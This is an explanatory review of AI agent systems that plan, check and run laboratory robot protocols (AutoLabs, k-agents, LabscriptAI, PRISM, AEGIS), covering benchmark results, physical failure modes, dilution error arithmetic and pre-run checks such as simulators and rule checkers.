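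AutoLabs's better configurations scored above 0.89 on particular challenging multi-plate syntheses, and the best average over all five experiments was about 0.87. A separate measure is the typical error in the quantity of each chemical in each vial, as a fraction of the range of quantities in the experiment. The best configuration, which used several agents, o3-mini throughout, the tools and guided checks, had an error of about 0.03.

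The choice of model had the largest effect on the accuracy of amounts. In multi-agent configurations, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini cut the error by 83 percent on average. Experiment 2 called for ethylene carbonate from a 1 percent stock solution, and GPT-4o tended to treat the stock as pure. Making 500 µL at 1 percent requires 500 µL of stock, but an agent that makes this mistake adds only 5 µL and gets a concentration of 0.01 percent. The tools didn't always prevent such errors. In Experiment 3, the agent passed "ammonia" to the concentration function instead of "28% ammonia", and the function returned the wrong concentration.

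Both models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current agent would achieve. The comparisons between designs may also be out of date. For example, dividing the work among sub-agents could matter less for models that are better at keeping track of long conversations.

Unguided checks reduced the error in amounts by 37 percent for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other types of agent. Reviewing the whole procedure may help the model notice that the quantities don't add up. However, the unguided checks always used o3-mini, so GPT-4o agents may have benefited mainly from a better model checking their work.

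The same checks lowered F1 because they tended to split the water for a vial across several steps. Panapitiya and colleagues call this an inefficiency, not a chemical error, because the total could still be right. On a real machine, splitting might also make the volume less accurate. RAINBOT, the low-cost liquid handler, had a spread of about 8 µL at 100 µL and about 10 µL at 1,000 µL. If the errors are independent, ten 100 µL dispenses would have a combined spread of about 25 µL, two and a half times that of a single 1,000 µL dispense.

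The team also tried retrieval, giving the clarifying sub-agent validated procedures from three similar experiments. In a multi-agent configuration without tools or checks, average F1 rose by 0.044. In one with tools and guided checks, it fell by 0.024 and the error in amounts grew by 0.028. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that the old procedures sometimes introduced irrelevant or conflicting instructions, but they didn't test this. The guided checks may also have already been fixing many of the omissions that examples help to prevent, leaving less to gain from retrieval. Both configurations did improve at the settings in Experiment 5, where an earlier procedure could show the agent how to use timers.

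Human help had mixed effects. When three data scientists and software engineers with little chemistry knowledge answered the agent's questions, its procedures for the simpler experiments were worse than with the automatic reply. One engineer who knew Big Kahuna well improved most of the scores but didn't notice that stir rates were missing and that caps were assigned to the wrong plate.

All five procedures from the engineer's sessions loaded into the robot's software and ran in a simulation mode in which the arms don't move. The team then ran Experiments 1 and 2 on the robot. The paper doesn't report physical runs of the other three, so it's unclear whether they would work on the robot. PNNL's statement that AutoLabs succeeded "in every instance" refers to translating the descriptions into steps.

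A file that loads has the right syntax and contains commands the machine accepts. For the experiment to work, the powder also has to flow, the caps have to seal and the reaction has to run for the intended time. In Experiment 5, AutoLabs inserted a delay that made the vial timers ineffective. A valid file can contain such a delay, and the robot would carry it out, so the samples would react for the wrong times. The engineer had the delay removed but did not notice that a command in the same experiment set the stirring speed to zero. Even for Experiments 1 and 2, the paper reports successful runs without giving measured concentrations, so the evidence shows only that the robot completed the procedures.

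### k-agents and procedures that depend on results

AutoLabs writes its procedure before the run, but in some experiments the next step depends on the result of the last one. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, a system built for such experiments. The team used it to calibrate a superconducting quantum processor, which stores information in small circuits called qubits and controls them with microwave pulses. The best frequency and strength for the pulses drift, so physicists have to keep measuring them and adjusting the pulses.

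In k-agents, each of 17 existing experiments has its own agent, which holds that experiment's documentation and writes the code to call it. When an instruction arrives, the software activates the three agents whose experiments resemble it most. Each checks whether its experiment fits the instruction and, if so, proposes a call. Another model compares the proposals and writes the final code. If no agent finds a match, the software activates more.

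For a longer procedure, an execution agent turns the laboratory's written instructions into a state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. The rules are written in ordinary language and applied by a model. After each experiment, an inspection agent examines the plot and writes a report, which the execution agent uses to decide whether to continue, repeat the stage or go back. In one run, a frequency measurement captured too few oscillations to give a reliable value, so the system repeated it with a longer measurement time.

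A state machine also limits how much the model has to read, because the model needs only the current rule and the latest report to choose the next stage, not the full history. This is another way to reduce the forgetting that led PNNL to divide AutoLabs into sub-agents.

K-agents with GPT-4o produced the right code for 97 percent of 80 test instructions drawn from eight experiments. Cao and colleagues then tested the system on three neighbouring qubits of a 16-qubit processor. It recalibrated a qubit whose settings they had deliberately shifted. In a three-hour search limited to 100 experiments, it found working settings for an operation that links two qubits, for less than $5 in model use. It also prepared and measured an entangled state of three qubits. These hardware results are stronger evidence than the 97 percent score because the processor's measurements showed whether the settings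 worked.

Cao and colleagues note that a failed experiment on quantum hardware does little damage and the system can try again. On a liquid handler, however, repeating a failed dispense could put too much liquid in the well if the first dispense had partly worked. Cao and colleagues' system also depends on clean code and documentation, and a person can stop the whole program but can't interrupt it at a chosen step. *QMClaw* (2026), which describes a later state-machine system for calibrating single qubits, notes that nearly all such frameworks are tailored to one laboratory or type of experiment.

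### LabscriptAI and scripts for several robots

LabscriptAI uses several agents to write and check Python scripts for different makes of liquid handler. *Autonomous Liquid-handling Robotics Scripting for Accessible and Responsible Protein Engineering* reports tests of it on 55 tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to a reader's comment quoting the full paper, 89.1 percent of the scripts passed simulation, more than the models alone or Opentrons' commercial assistant achieved. The reader had seen scripts pass simulation but produce errors as soon as someone uploaded them, and asked how many of LabscriptAI's would run on the robot.

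Setty and colleagues also point out that the benchmark measures whether a script is executable, not whether it follows the biological rules of the assay. For example, a script that used the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control that is supposed to contain no DNA would pass the simulation, even though the control would be useless.

LabscriptAI has also automated physical experiments, producing and measuring 298 variants of green fluorescent protein that 53 student teams had designed. The best variant performed about as well as a heavily optimised reference protein. That performance is mostly due to the students' design, but the campaign shows that the scripts could complete a long workflow and produce usable measurements. The results don't include a failure rate per script, so they can't be compared directly with the 89.1 percent.

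ProtoPilot, a newer system described in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), checks that the code runs and matches the written protocol, that the wells are consistent with the layout, and that the liquid-handling steps are complete. Its developers tested it on 294 synthetic-biology tasks and also ran experiments in the laboratory.

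### Steps that nobody wrote down

Written protocols omit much of what experienced people do. Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025), in *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, observe that scientists learn small variations and troubleshooting through hands-on work and rarely document them. An agent following the protocol may not fill these gaps, which a colleague would fill without noticing.

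In the AutoLabs tests, procedures omitted the waiting time in at most about 3 percent of cases when the request stated it clearly, but in 22 percent of cases in Experiment 3, which asked for heating "overnight". Agents omitted a final cooling step about half the time when the request didn't mention it, and almost never when it did. *LabCompiler* (2026) proposes repairing an incomplete protocol before translating it for particular equipment, but its developers have not yet validated this in real laboratory experiments.

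A chemist would immediately understand a request to make a twofold dilution series of fluorescein, a fluorescent dye, in all eight rows of a 96-well plate, from column 1 to column 11, with column 12 as a blank. But the request doesn't specify volumes, mixing, tips or how much liquid to load. *Fluorescein Serial Dilution (1:2)* (Gao, 2025), a protocol by LabscriptAI's first author, supplies most of these details. The robot puts 100 µL of buffer in columns 2 to 12 and 200 µL of dye in column 1, then moves 100 µL from each column to the next, through column 11. Each transfer halves the concentration, so column 11 should end up with 1/1,024 of the original.

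**Mixing.** A liquid handler mixes by drawing liquid up and pushing it out again, so the agent has to turn "mix" into a number of cycles, a volume and a speed. Gao uses three cycles of 150 µL, which would take six seconds per column at an illustrative speed of 150 µL per second. If a well is poorly mixed, the next transfer may take liquid whose concentration differs from the well's average, and the error compounds across transfers. If each of the ten transfers carried 5 percent too little dye, column 11 would be 40 percent too weak.

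A pipette can't collect all the liquid in a reservoir. Gao recommends adding 500 µL to cover this leftover liquid, called the dead volume. Eight wells of dye at 200 µL each need 1.6 mL, or 2.1 mL with the extra, and 88 wells of buffer at 100 µL each need 8.8 mL, or 9.3 mL with the extra. One part of the protocol gives a minimum of 2.5 mL of dye, which is enough, but another gives 2 mL, which is 0.1 mL less than Gao's own recommendation. An agent that used the lower figure could draw air instead of dye for the last wells.

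The protocol is also inconsistent about tips. According to one note, the robot uses new tips for every column of buffer, which takes 11 columns of tips. The dye and the dilution take one more each, for a total of 13, but the rack holds only 12. According to another note, the robot can use a single column of tips for all the buffer, which is safe because those wells are still empty. The agent could then use fresh tips for each of the ten dilution transfers, since 1 + 1 + 10 uses exactly one rack. Reusing tips for the dilution would save plastic but might carry traces of stronger dye into weaker wells.

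Liquid is transferred into column 11 but not out of it, so each of its wells ends up with 200 µL while the other wells hold 100 µL. The depth of liquid can affect a fluorescence reading, so Gao's protocol discards 100 µL from each well in column 11 at the end.

The agent can calculate the dead volume and the number of tips from the layout. It should ask the researcher how accurate the most dilute wells need to be, because that determines whether reusing tips is acceptable. A tested dilution routine would have most of these choices built in, while an agent writing a new script has to get each one right. A simulator that tracks tips would catch the attempt to use a thirteenth column of tips, but it would accept a script with no mixing.

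## How a physical failure differs from an error in text

An experiment can fail because the script omits a mixing step. It can also fail when the script is correct, because the pipette draws air or a reagent has degraded. The investigator must tell these cases apart, because rewriting the script can add a missing mixing step but can't restore a degraded reagent.

### Six classes of failure

| Class | Laboratory example | Usual sign |
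|---|---|---|
| Code that will not run | A script calls a heater function by a name that does not exist | An error message |
| Code that runs but breaks a rule of the experiment | A script dispenses the reference samples for a protein assay from strongest to weakest, so traces of the strong ones get into the weak ones | None until someone analyses the data |
| A command outside the equipment's limits | An agent asks for 120 °C from a heater with a maximum of 95 °C | A refusal, if the device or its driver enforces the limit |
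| A correct command carried out badly | A pipette draws in a bubble and delivers 60 µL instead of 100 µL | Often none |
| A correct action measured wrongly | The right volume reaches the well, but a bubble on the surface scatters the plate reader's light | A number that looks plausible |
| Slow drift in instruments or reagents | A lamp dims, or an enzyme loses activity, over several weeks | A trend that can look like a result |

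The benchmark *LabRobFail* (2026) divides laboratory robot failures more finely, into 11 types, though most of them concern how an arm moves, grips or finds its target.

A careful reader of the script could, in principle, find a wrong function name, a broken experimental rule or an excessive temperature before the run starts, but not a physical fault such as a bubble or a dimming lamp.

The rules of an experiment are easy to break because the robot's software has no information about what the liquids are for. Setty and colleagues planted such errors in scripts for the OT-2. One PCR script left out the master mix, the blend of enzyme and other ingredients that copies the DNA. Another ran a dilution series in the wrong direction.

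The limits on a command can come from the machine or from the people in charge of it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that requested sample injections on an analytical instrument, within a budget and a list of approved methods. Software refused 12 of its requests. Nine never left the laboratory's server, and the service on the instrument's computer rejected the other three. No sample was affected, so these mistakes did about as little harm as a line of code that fails to run. Exceeding a limit that nothing enforces is far more serious, because the machine then attempts the command.

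The six classes describe causes, and several causes can produce the same symptom. If a synthesis ends with no signal from the product, the robot may have failed to add a reactant, the detector may have missed the product, or the reaction may not work. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), which considers autonomous laboratories in orbit, treats these as an operational failure, an unreliable measurement and a valid negative result. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction and argues that a success flag cannot separate the three. Separating them requires an independent physical reference, such as a balance reading, a pressure trace or a second assay based on a different principle.

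A-Lab, the materials laboratory at Berkeley, made 41 of its 58 target compounds. Setty and colleagues mention it as a reminder that a robot can run without the experiment working. Some of the other 17 compounds may not form under the conditions tried, which would be a finding about chemistry, so the misses can't all be assumed to be machine faults.

Without an independent reference, an agent has to infer instrument faults from patterns in its results. The agent in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) ran chemistry campaigns overnight and was set to halt after five analyses in a row with no yield or no detectable peak, because such a streak suggests a broken instrument. The rule's reliability depends on how often experiments fail when the instrument is working. If 20 percent of experiments give no yield and the results are independent, all five in a set will fail by chance about 3 times in 10,000. If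 60 percent give no yield, this will happen about 8 times in 100. An optimiser also tends to propose similar conditions one after another, so failed experiments cluster and the rule becomes less reliable. Measurements arrived about once an hour, so a real fault could waste five hours of samples before the agent halted.

### An eight-step dilution

Small transfer errors compound along a dilution series like the one in the fluorescein protocol. Chemists also use such a series to test a compound at a range of concentrations. Suppose eight wells each hold 100 µL of buffer. The robot moves 100 µL of the compound from a source well into well 1 and mixes it, then moves 100 µL from well 1 into well 2, and so on to well 8. Each transfer should halve the concentration, so the concentration in well 8 should be 1/256 of the original.

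Now suppose that every transfer delivers only 95 µL. The receiving well holds 195 µL, of which 95 µL came from the stronger well, so each step multiplies the concentration by 95/195, or 0.487, instead of 1/2. After *n* transfers, the actual concentration as a fraction of the intended one is

(95/195)ⁿ ÷ (1/2)ⁿ = (190/195)ⁿ.

For *n* = 8 this is 0.812, so the eighth well is about 19 percent too weak. The error per step is 2.6 percent rather than 5 percent because a short transfer also leaves less liquid in the receiving well.

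In a third case, the fourth transfer delivers nothing and the other seven are perfect. The table gives the concentrations for a source of 256 units.

| Well | As intended | Every transfer delivers 95 µL | Fourth transfer delivers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 124.7 | 128 |
| 2 | 64 | 60.8 | 64 |
| 3 | 32 | 29.6 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.7 | 0 |
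| 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

On a robot without sensors in the tip, the command log records eight transfers of 100 µL as successful in all three cases.

Both faults can produce plausible but wrong results. The failed transfer makes the compound seem to stop working abruptly between wells 3 and 4, which a researcher could mistake for a threshold. With the short transfers, an agent that calculated the compound's potency from the intended concentrations would underestimate it.

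The failed transfer does leave a visible trace. Well 3 keeps 200 µL because nothing left it, and the fifth transfer then removes almost everything from well 4. A person or a camera might detect one full well next to one that is nearly dry. The short transfers are harder to see. If the pipette also draws up only 95 µL each time, wells 1 to 7 all finish with the correct 100 µL.

A 5 percent shortfall at this volume would be large for a robot in good condition. Opentrons gives accuracy limits of ±1.5 percent at 200 µL and ±10 percent at 5 µL for one version of its 96-channel pipette. A constant shortfall of 1.5 percent would leave the eighth well about 6 percent too weak. Random errors would do less damage than a bias that pushes every step the same way, because some transfers would run high and others low. Weighing the liquid can reveal a bias, since the balance reading does not depend on what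 the robot was told to do. Hambidge, Corless and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Inherent Biases in Liquid Handling Robotics*, studied the accuracy and precision of an automated workflow on two platforms with built-in balances.

### Undoing and repeating an action

Physical and digital mistakes differ only in degree in how easily they can be undone. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's customer records, no command will bring them back, and a payment or an email can be just as hard to recall. Some physical mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, a robot arm that puts a plate on the wrong shelf can usually move it to the right one.

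A physical failure differs in kind from an error in text because nobody can make an exact copy of a physical sample beforehand. A programmer can copy a database, let the agent work on the original, and restore the copy if something goes wrong. A technician can divide a blood sample into portions and freeze some of them, but each portion is smaller than the whole, freezing may change it, and a thawed portion has a different history from the one the agent spoiled. Even when a cell line grows, the new cells are only approximately the same as the old.

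Experiments also use up supplies, just as computing uses electricity, time and money. Most laboratory supplies, such as buffer and plastic tips, are just as replaceable and differ only in cost. The loss is much more serious when the sample is unique, such as a piece of a patient's tumour. Measurement can also consume a sample. Secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) fires a beam of ions at a solid and analyses the material knocked off its surface, so every repeat destroys a little more. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an autonomous run of 35 such measurements, five of which were repeats to correct earlier ones.

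Repeating a command can cause trouble in software as well. If a shop's payment request times out, the shop doesn't know whether the customer has paid, and a second request might charge them twice. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank's system ignores a duplicate request. They call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Some laboratory commands are idempotent, such as setting a heater to 60 °C, but repeating a command to dispense 100 µL adds another 100 µL.

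A unique number wouldn't solve the problem for a pipette. The software could recognise the second command as a duplicate, but it couldn't determine how much of the first dispense had reached the well. Suppose one step of the dilution delivers only 60 µL of the intended 100 µL, and the agent responds to the error by repeating the whole transfer. Without the repeat, the well's concentration is 60/160, or 0.375, of the previous well's, which is 25 percent too weak. With the repeat, it is 160/260, or 0.615, which is 23 percent too strong. Repeating the transfer would have worked only if nothing had arrived the first time.

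*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* adds that repeating a dispense changes the risk of contamination as well as the amount and concentration. Retrying can also make the original fault worse, as when Claude retried a bubbly protein sample at Genentech and stirred up more bubbles. Starting again with a new sample avoids this, but the new sample has a different history, so comparing it with the other samples on the plate may no longer be fair. A programmer can run a test a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, but a lab can't do this with a physical sample because matter can't be copied exactly, which is also why the sample has no backup.

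Other faults persist no matter how many times the agent retries. During the PACE-SIMS run, the ion source developed a fault, and the measurement passed quality control on the third attempt, after an operator had realigned the source.

### Silence, hidden state and time

Software can fail silently too. A spreadsheet formula that leaves out the last row gives a wrong total with no error message, and people may use that total for years. Instruments and software differ only in degree in this respect, and a well-equipped liquid handler may fail silently less often than a badly written program.

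Checking for a physical failure differs in kind from checking for an error in text. A program can read every row of a spreadsheet exactly and add the rows up again, but it can't check the volume in a well until an instrument has measured it. Balances, cameras and pressure sensors have their own errors, and a probe lowered into the liquid may carry some of it away. Adding a check to a laboratory can therefore mean buying and calibrating a sensor.

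*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), which proposes software for laboratories that run experiments designed by AI, separates explicit failures from implicit ones. In an explicit failure, a device reports an error or becomes unavailable. In an implicit failure, the device keeps working, but an assumption behind the results is no longer true. For example, a CO₂ incubator adjusts its gas supply until its sensor gives the right reading. If the sensor is miscalibrated, the incubator holds CO₂ steady at the wrong level while displaying the right one. The CO₂ level affects the acidity of the liquid in which cells grow.

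An explicit failure quickly stops the work that depends on the device. Implicit failures build up over many runs, and this is worse when software chooses the experiments. Setty and colleagues observe that the bad data enter the predictive model, which then influences the next experiments.

The incubator's true CO₂ level is an example of hidden state, meaning a condition that affects the result but that the agent cannot see. Programs also have hidden state, in leftover files, caches and the settings of remote servers. A developer with access to the machine can usually inspect these, though a server that belongs to another company may be as hard to inspect as a laboratory instrument. In a laboratory, much of the hidden state was never recorded. For example, an atomic force microscope scans a surface with a very fine probe, and the probe's condition affects the image. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026)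 tries to recover the past condition and calibration of one microscope's probes from several years of its files, because nobody had written them down.

Samples also have hidden state, which is especially difficult to deal with in soft matter such as gels, polymers and suspensions of fine particles. Two samples with the same recipe can behave differently because the order of mixing, the time between steps or the conditions in the room differed. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes such a laboratory as a partially observable decision process. The agent sees only measurements that depend on the underlying state, so it should hold a range of beliefs about that state and revise them. A simpler agent treats each recipe as an independent trial with a single true answer, so if a warmer room changes the results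 in the afternoon, it will attribute the change to the recipe.

Timing problems are common in both software and laboratory work. In software, logins expire, prices change, and two programs can interfere by writing to the same file at once. However, an operator can suspend a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and later resume it from exactly the same state. When an operator stops a robot, the liquid on its deck continues to react, cool or evaporate.

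How much harm a delay does depends on the sample. In the PACE-SIMS run, autonomous operation resumed 13 minutes after the measurement that led the system to call for help. A wait like that is usually harmless for solid samples in a vacuum chamber, but it would more than double the reaction time of a 10-minute enzyme assay. An emergency stop could therefore protect the equipment but spoil the data. Cooling the sample can approximate pausing the reaction, but only if the reaction slows down enough in the cold. The qPCR set-up at the University of Washington, for example, holds the sample at 4 °C.

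### Tetsuwan's pipetting campaign

An experiment can also be invalid when no machine has failed. The compiler in Tetsuwan Scientific's automated biology platform turns a general protocol into settings for particular machines. To choose good settings, it has to predict how precise each kind of liquid transfer will be. The company ran a closed-loop campaign to improve those predictions, measuring 9,143 dispenses of four liquids across 300 types of transfer and 1,508 conditions.

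*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that when Tetsuwan analysed the results, about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates rather than from pipetting. Water leaves the outer wells faster because they are more exposed, and 36 of the 96 wells on a standard plate are on the edge. If a well loses 3 µL out of 100 before the measurement, a perfect dispense can look like a 3 percent error. The company already knew about the effect but was surprised by its size.

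Suppose the robot had tested small transfers mostly in the outer wells and large ones in the middle. The small transfers would have looked less precise than they were, and more data would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Even a perfect fault detector on the pipette would have found nothing, because the pipette was working correctly. In a closed loop, the software would also have chosen later tests based on the misleading results.

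To correct its measurements, Tetsuwan randomised the order of the dispenses so that no type of transfer was tied to a particular time or place on the plate. Randomising does not stop the evaporation, but it turns a bias into scatter, which averages out over many measurements. The company also filled the wells to a constant volume beforehand so that differences in depth would not affect the readings, excluded bubbles from the measurements, and used blanks to measure the background signal from everything except the substance of interest. The company says most of the work in the project went into designing the experimental loop rather than into the model.

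If "variation" means variance, removing a third of it would reduce the standard deviation, the typical spread of the results, by about 18 percent. That is still larger than the campaign's demonstrated improvement, a prediction about 12 percent more accurate than the manufacturer's specification.

Tetsuwan took unusual care over its measurements, but two different counts of its main result have been published. The company reports that its model beat the specification in 33 of 45 sessions held back for testing, while Anthropic's summary, which noze repeats, gives 31 of 45. Both counts favour the model. If the model and the specification predicted equally well, a split at least as lopsided as 33 to 12 would occur about 0.25 percent of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 31 to 14 about 1.6 percent of the time.

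The campaign doesn't fit neatly into any of the six classes. The closest is a correct action measured wrongly, but the instrument may have measured the contents of each well accurately. The mistake was to interpret the measurements as a property of the pipette.

### Infeasible proposals and drift

Much of the research on self-driving laboratories concerns the optimiser, the algorithm that chooses the next experiment. Chen and colleagues conclude that these laboratories fail more often because of the physical difficulties of running them than because of a slightly weak optimiser. In their view, the most frequent failures come from proposed experiments that the laboratory cannot carry out, and drift then makes the problem worse.

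An infeasible proposal can look reasonable as a list of ingredients. In soft matter, the mixture may separate into layers, clog the dispenser or set into a gel before the robot has finished. Chen and colleagues write the agent's choice at step *t* as an action *a*ₜ from a feasible set *A*(*h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ is the history of actions and observations so far. For a heater, the set has a fixed boundary that a driver can check, but for a gel nobody knows the exact boundary, and the agent locates it partly by crossing it.

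What the agent learns depends on how the software records the failure. If the software records a clogged dispense as a yield of zero, the optimiser will treat the recipe as one that makes a poor material, although the material was never made. If the software discards the run, the optimiser may propose a similar recipe and clog the dispenser again. Chen and colleagues recommend logging execution failures with their causes and using them to build a separate model of what is feasible. This works only if the recorded cause is correct. If a worn seal caused the failure but the software attributes it to the recipe, the agent will learn to avoid a usable range of recipes.

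Drift makes the same action give a different result later in the campaign. Suppose a detector loses 0.5 percent of its sensitivity with each run. By the fortieth run its readings are 18 percent too low, and a recipe as good as the first one looks much worse. An agent that compares them will prefer the early recipes for no chemical reason. The remedy is to measure something whose value shouldn't change. The run in *PACE-SIMS* included reference measurements along the way and a final one to check for drift. These and other auxiliary measurements took up six of the 35, and corrective repeats took up another five, so nearly a third went to something other than the planned samples. A plan with no allowance for drift would leave out these extra measurements.

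The evidence for Chen and colleagues' ranking is fairly weak. Their paper is a narrative review with a table of ten representative systems or types of problem, some only partly demonstrated. It doesn't count failures by cause, so "more often" is a judgement based on knowledge of the literature rather than a measured rate. They also chose a field in which mixtures are unusually likely to gel, clog or separate. A laboratory that works with thin, stable liquids might have far fewer infeasible proposals.

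The ranking could also be biased because hardware failures are easier to notice than poor optimisation. Everybody notices a clogged dispenser because it stops the run. But when a mediocre optimiser finishes its campaign and returns a decent material, nobody knows that a better material existed unless they search the same space again by another method. To compare the two causes properly, laboratories would have to record every stopped or invalid run and why it failed, and repeat some campaigns with a different optimiser on the same equipment.

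## Checking instructions before anything moves

A script can be free of coding errors and still ruin an experiment, so laboratories use several kinds of pre-run check. The table orders them by how much information they require, from the code alone to the state of the lab bench.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A misspelt command or a missing value | A request for more tips than the deck holds |
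| The vendor's simulator | A request for more tips than the deck holds | One tip used for a DNA sample and then for the control without DNA |
| Numerical limits | 120 °C on a heater with a maximum of 95 °C | 90 °C for an enzyme that stops working at 60 °C |
| Geometry and collisions | An arm pushing a plate into a closed machine | A plate that reaches the plate reader with its seal still on |
| Rules of the experiment | One tip used for a DNA sample and then for the control | A mistake that nobody has written a rule about |
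| Actual state of the bench | A tip rack in the wrong slot | The right reservoir filled with the wrong liquid |

The checks near the top are usually fast and need few resources, so it makes sense to run them first. A check of the bench has to come last because its result is valid only until somebody moves something.

### Syntax, simulators and numerical limits

A syntax check reads the instructions without running them. Argonne National Laboratory runs several robots with software called MADSci, which takes a file listing robot actions in order. MADSci checks whether the file has all the required fields, whether each robot exists in the laboratory and can perform its assigned action, and whether the values are the right type for that action (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM*). An instruction to put a plate into a thermocycler, the machine that heats and cools samples for PCR, passes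 all of these checks even if the thermocycler's lid is shut.

A simulator goes further by running the script with software in place of the hardware. This catches errors that depend on earlier steps, such as drawing up liquid before picking up a tip. Opentrons provides a command-line simulator and has added a visual version that shows every successful step up to an error. According to The Robot Report, the visual version accepts any valid protocol for the Flex, and scientists can use it without interrupting the robot's other work. The simulator won't flag a reused tip that should have been changed, though an experienced biologist might notice it on the screen.

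*LabCompiler* scores whether code runs separately from whether it does what the experiment needs. A laboratory that checked only whether scripts ran would overestimate how many were right. The paper's software produced code that met the device's constraints, and passed a simulator where one existed, for 63.3 percent of the tasks that a machine could do. Two language models then judged whether the code still carried out the intended experiment, giving an average score of 53.8 out of 100. Both figures were higher than those of any general-purpose model in the comparison, but they measure different things and can't be subtracted from each other.

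Numerical limits are easy to check when the software describes an action before performing it. In Bluesky, the Python library used at the Brookhaven synchrotron, a plan produces messages describing what should happen and doesn't communicate with the hardware itself. Bluesky's *Simulation and Error Checking* describes how a function can compare these messages with the limits without moving the motors. But two heaters that share a power supply can overload it even if each stays within its own limit, unless someone has also set a limit on the total.

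### How PRISM plans and rehearses an experiment

PRISM, also from Argonne, writes experiments for several machines and rehearses them in a digital twin. An agent searches the web for a procedure, or a researcher supplies one. A planning agent turns the procedure into numbered steps with volumes, wells and deck positions. A critique agent looks for missing information, inconsistent volumes and logical gaps, and a validator agent corrects the steps and sends them back for another critique. In the tests, this loop ran for up to three rounds.

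A reasoning model then converts the plan into a file for MADSci. "Seal the plate" may become several actions, because an arm has to fetch the plate and carry it to the sealer before the sealer can start. MADSci runs the file as it would in the laboratory, but sends the commands to simulated robots.

To build the twin, Hsu and colleagues took computer models of the machines, added solid surfaces and moving joints, and arranged them to match the real room. The simulation reports an error if:

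- objects collide unexpectedly (a gripper is allowed to touch the plate it picks up);
- a plate is missing from the place where the arm tries to collect it;
- the arm tries to put down a plate that it isn't holding;
- a position is out of reach or a joint can't bend far enough.

The rehearsal stops at an error, and the model receives an English description naming the objects involved. The model revises the file, and the rehearsal starts again.

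For a PCR experiment, five of the six models tested left out the command to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting a plate. On real equipment, the arm would have pushed the plate into a closed machine. Hsu and colleagues counted how many simulation runs each model needed:

| Model | Simulation runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | Valid |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | Valid |
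| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | Valid |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | Valid |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | Valid |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | Passed the simulation, but never removed the plate's seal |

After one error message, the models that needed two runs corrected the mistake everywhere they had made it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the instance in the message, so the next rehearsal stopped at the next closed lid.

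The last row shows why a person still has to review the plan. The plate reader needs an unsealed plate to give correct results, but a sealed plate also fits into the reader, so the simulation produced no error. A researcher noticed the missing step and told the model, which added it.

Hsu and colleagues also tried replacing the simulation with self-review. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would put two plates in the plate reader at the same time. On review, the model detected the conflict and revised the plan to move the first plate to a shelf that the arm used for transfers. It then found that the plate would block the shelf and changed the plate's location again. After a final review, it reported that the file was ready, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines and held some plates in the wrong orientation.

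This result comes from one model on one deliberately difficult plan, and newer models may do better. The model's instructions included each robot's special requirements, so it probably had the information about the lids and failed to apply it. A simulation applies such a requirement every time an arm moves. Self-review may work better for quantities, which a model can recalculate from the text, and AutoLabs's self-checks reduced errors in amounts. Another option is to have a different model do the review. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols into Robotic Laboratory* does this so that the reviewer is less likely to share the writer's biases, and allows up to three rounds of correction. However, a second model that reads only text still can't simulate the robots' movements to detect a collision.

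The PCR experiment worked on the real robots. The wells with DNA gave a strong signal, the controls stayed at background, and the readings were consistent with those from a scientist who did the experiment by hand. PRISM also planned a Cell Painting experiment, which stains cells with several dyes, but the laboratory lacked the equipment to run it. All six models produced a valid robot file for this experiment on the first attempt, mainly because it involves fewer kinds of robot. A twin of this kind is therefore most useful when several machines pass plates to each other.

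The comparison between models is less reliable for the planning stage. Hsu and colleagues used one of GPT-5's own PCR plans as the reference answer after a biologist approved it. This guaranteed GPT-5 a perfect score, while another model could lose points for a different but equally good plan.

The twin simulates surfaces, joints and plates but no liquid, so it can't reveal a bubble in a pipette tip. Setty and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PRISM, explain that the drawing up and dispensing of liquid happen outside the simulated scene. In the PCR file, all the pipetting is a single action, "run protocol" on the OT-2, followed by 17 actions that mostly move the plate and open or close machines. Adding simulated liquid would help with predictable problems, such as a thick liquid that needs a slower flow rate. It couldn't show whether a particular tip will draw in a bubble, because that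 depends on details of the real tip and liquid that nobody has measured.

### How AEGIS checks the rules of an experiment

AEGIS, which Argonne researchers released in July 2026, has a rule checker that reads a script before the run and a camera monitor that watches the pipette during it. The rule checker addresses errors that a simulator accepts, such as this simplified command:

```
transfer(5, [dna, water], [A1, B1])
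```

The robot puts 5 µL of DNA into A1 and then 5 µL of water into B1, which is the control. Unless the script sets an option called `new_tip`, the robot uses one tip for the whole command and may carry DNA into the control.

Setty and colleagues wrote 22 rules for five types of experiment. Each rule has an identifier, a sentence in ordinary language, a severity and a list of the experiments it applies to. One requires a fresh tip between any DNA sample and the control. Others require mixing after each dilution step or forbid adding a drug to an untreated well.

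A language model receives the rules, a guide to the robot's commands and the script in one request. It identifies the type of experiment, goes through the rules one at a time, lists the wells where the script breaks a rule, and gives a verdict. The model is useful because the same mistake can take many forms in code. For example, a tip may carry over through a loop or a default setting, which a simple search for suspicious text would miss.

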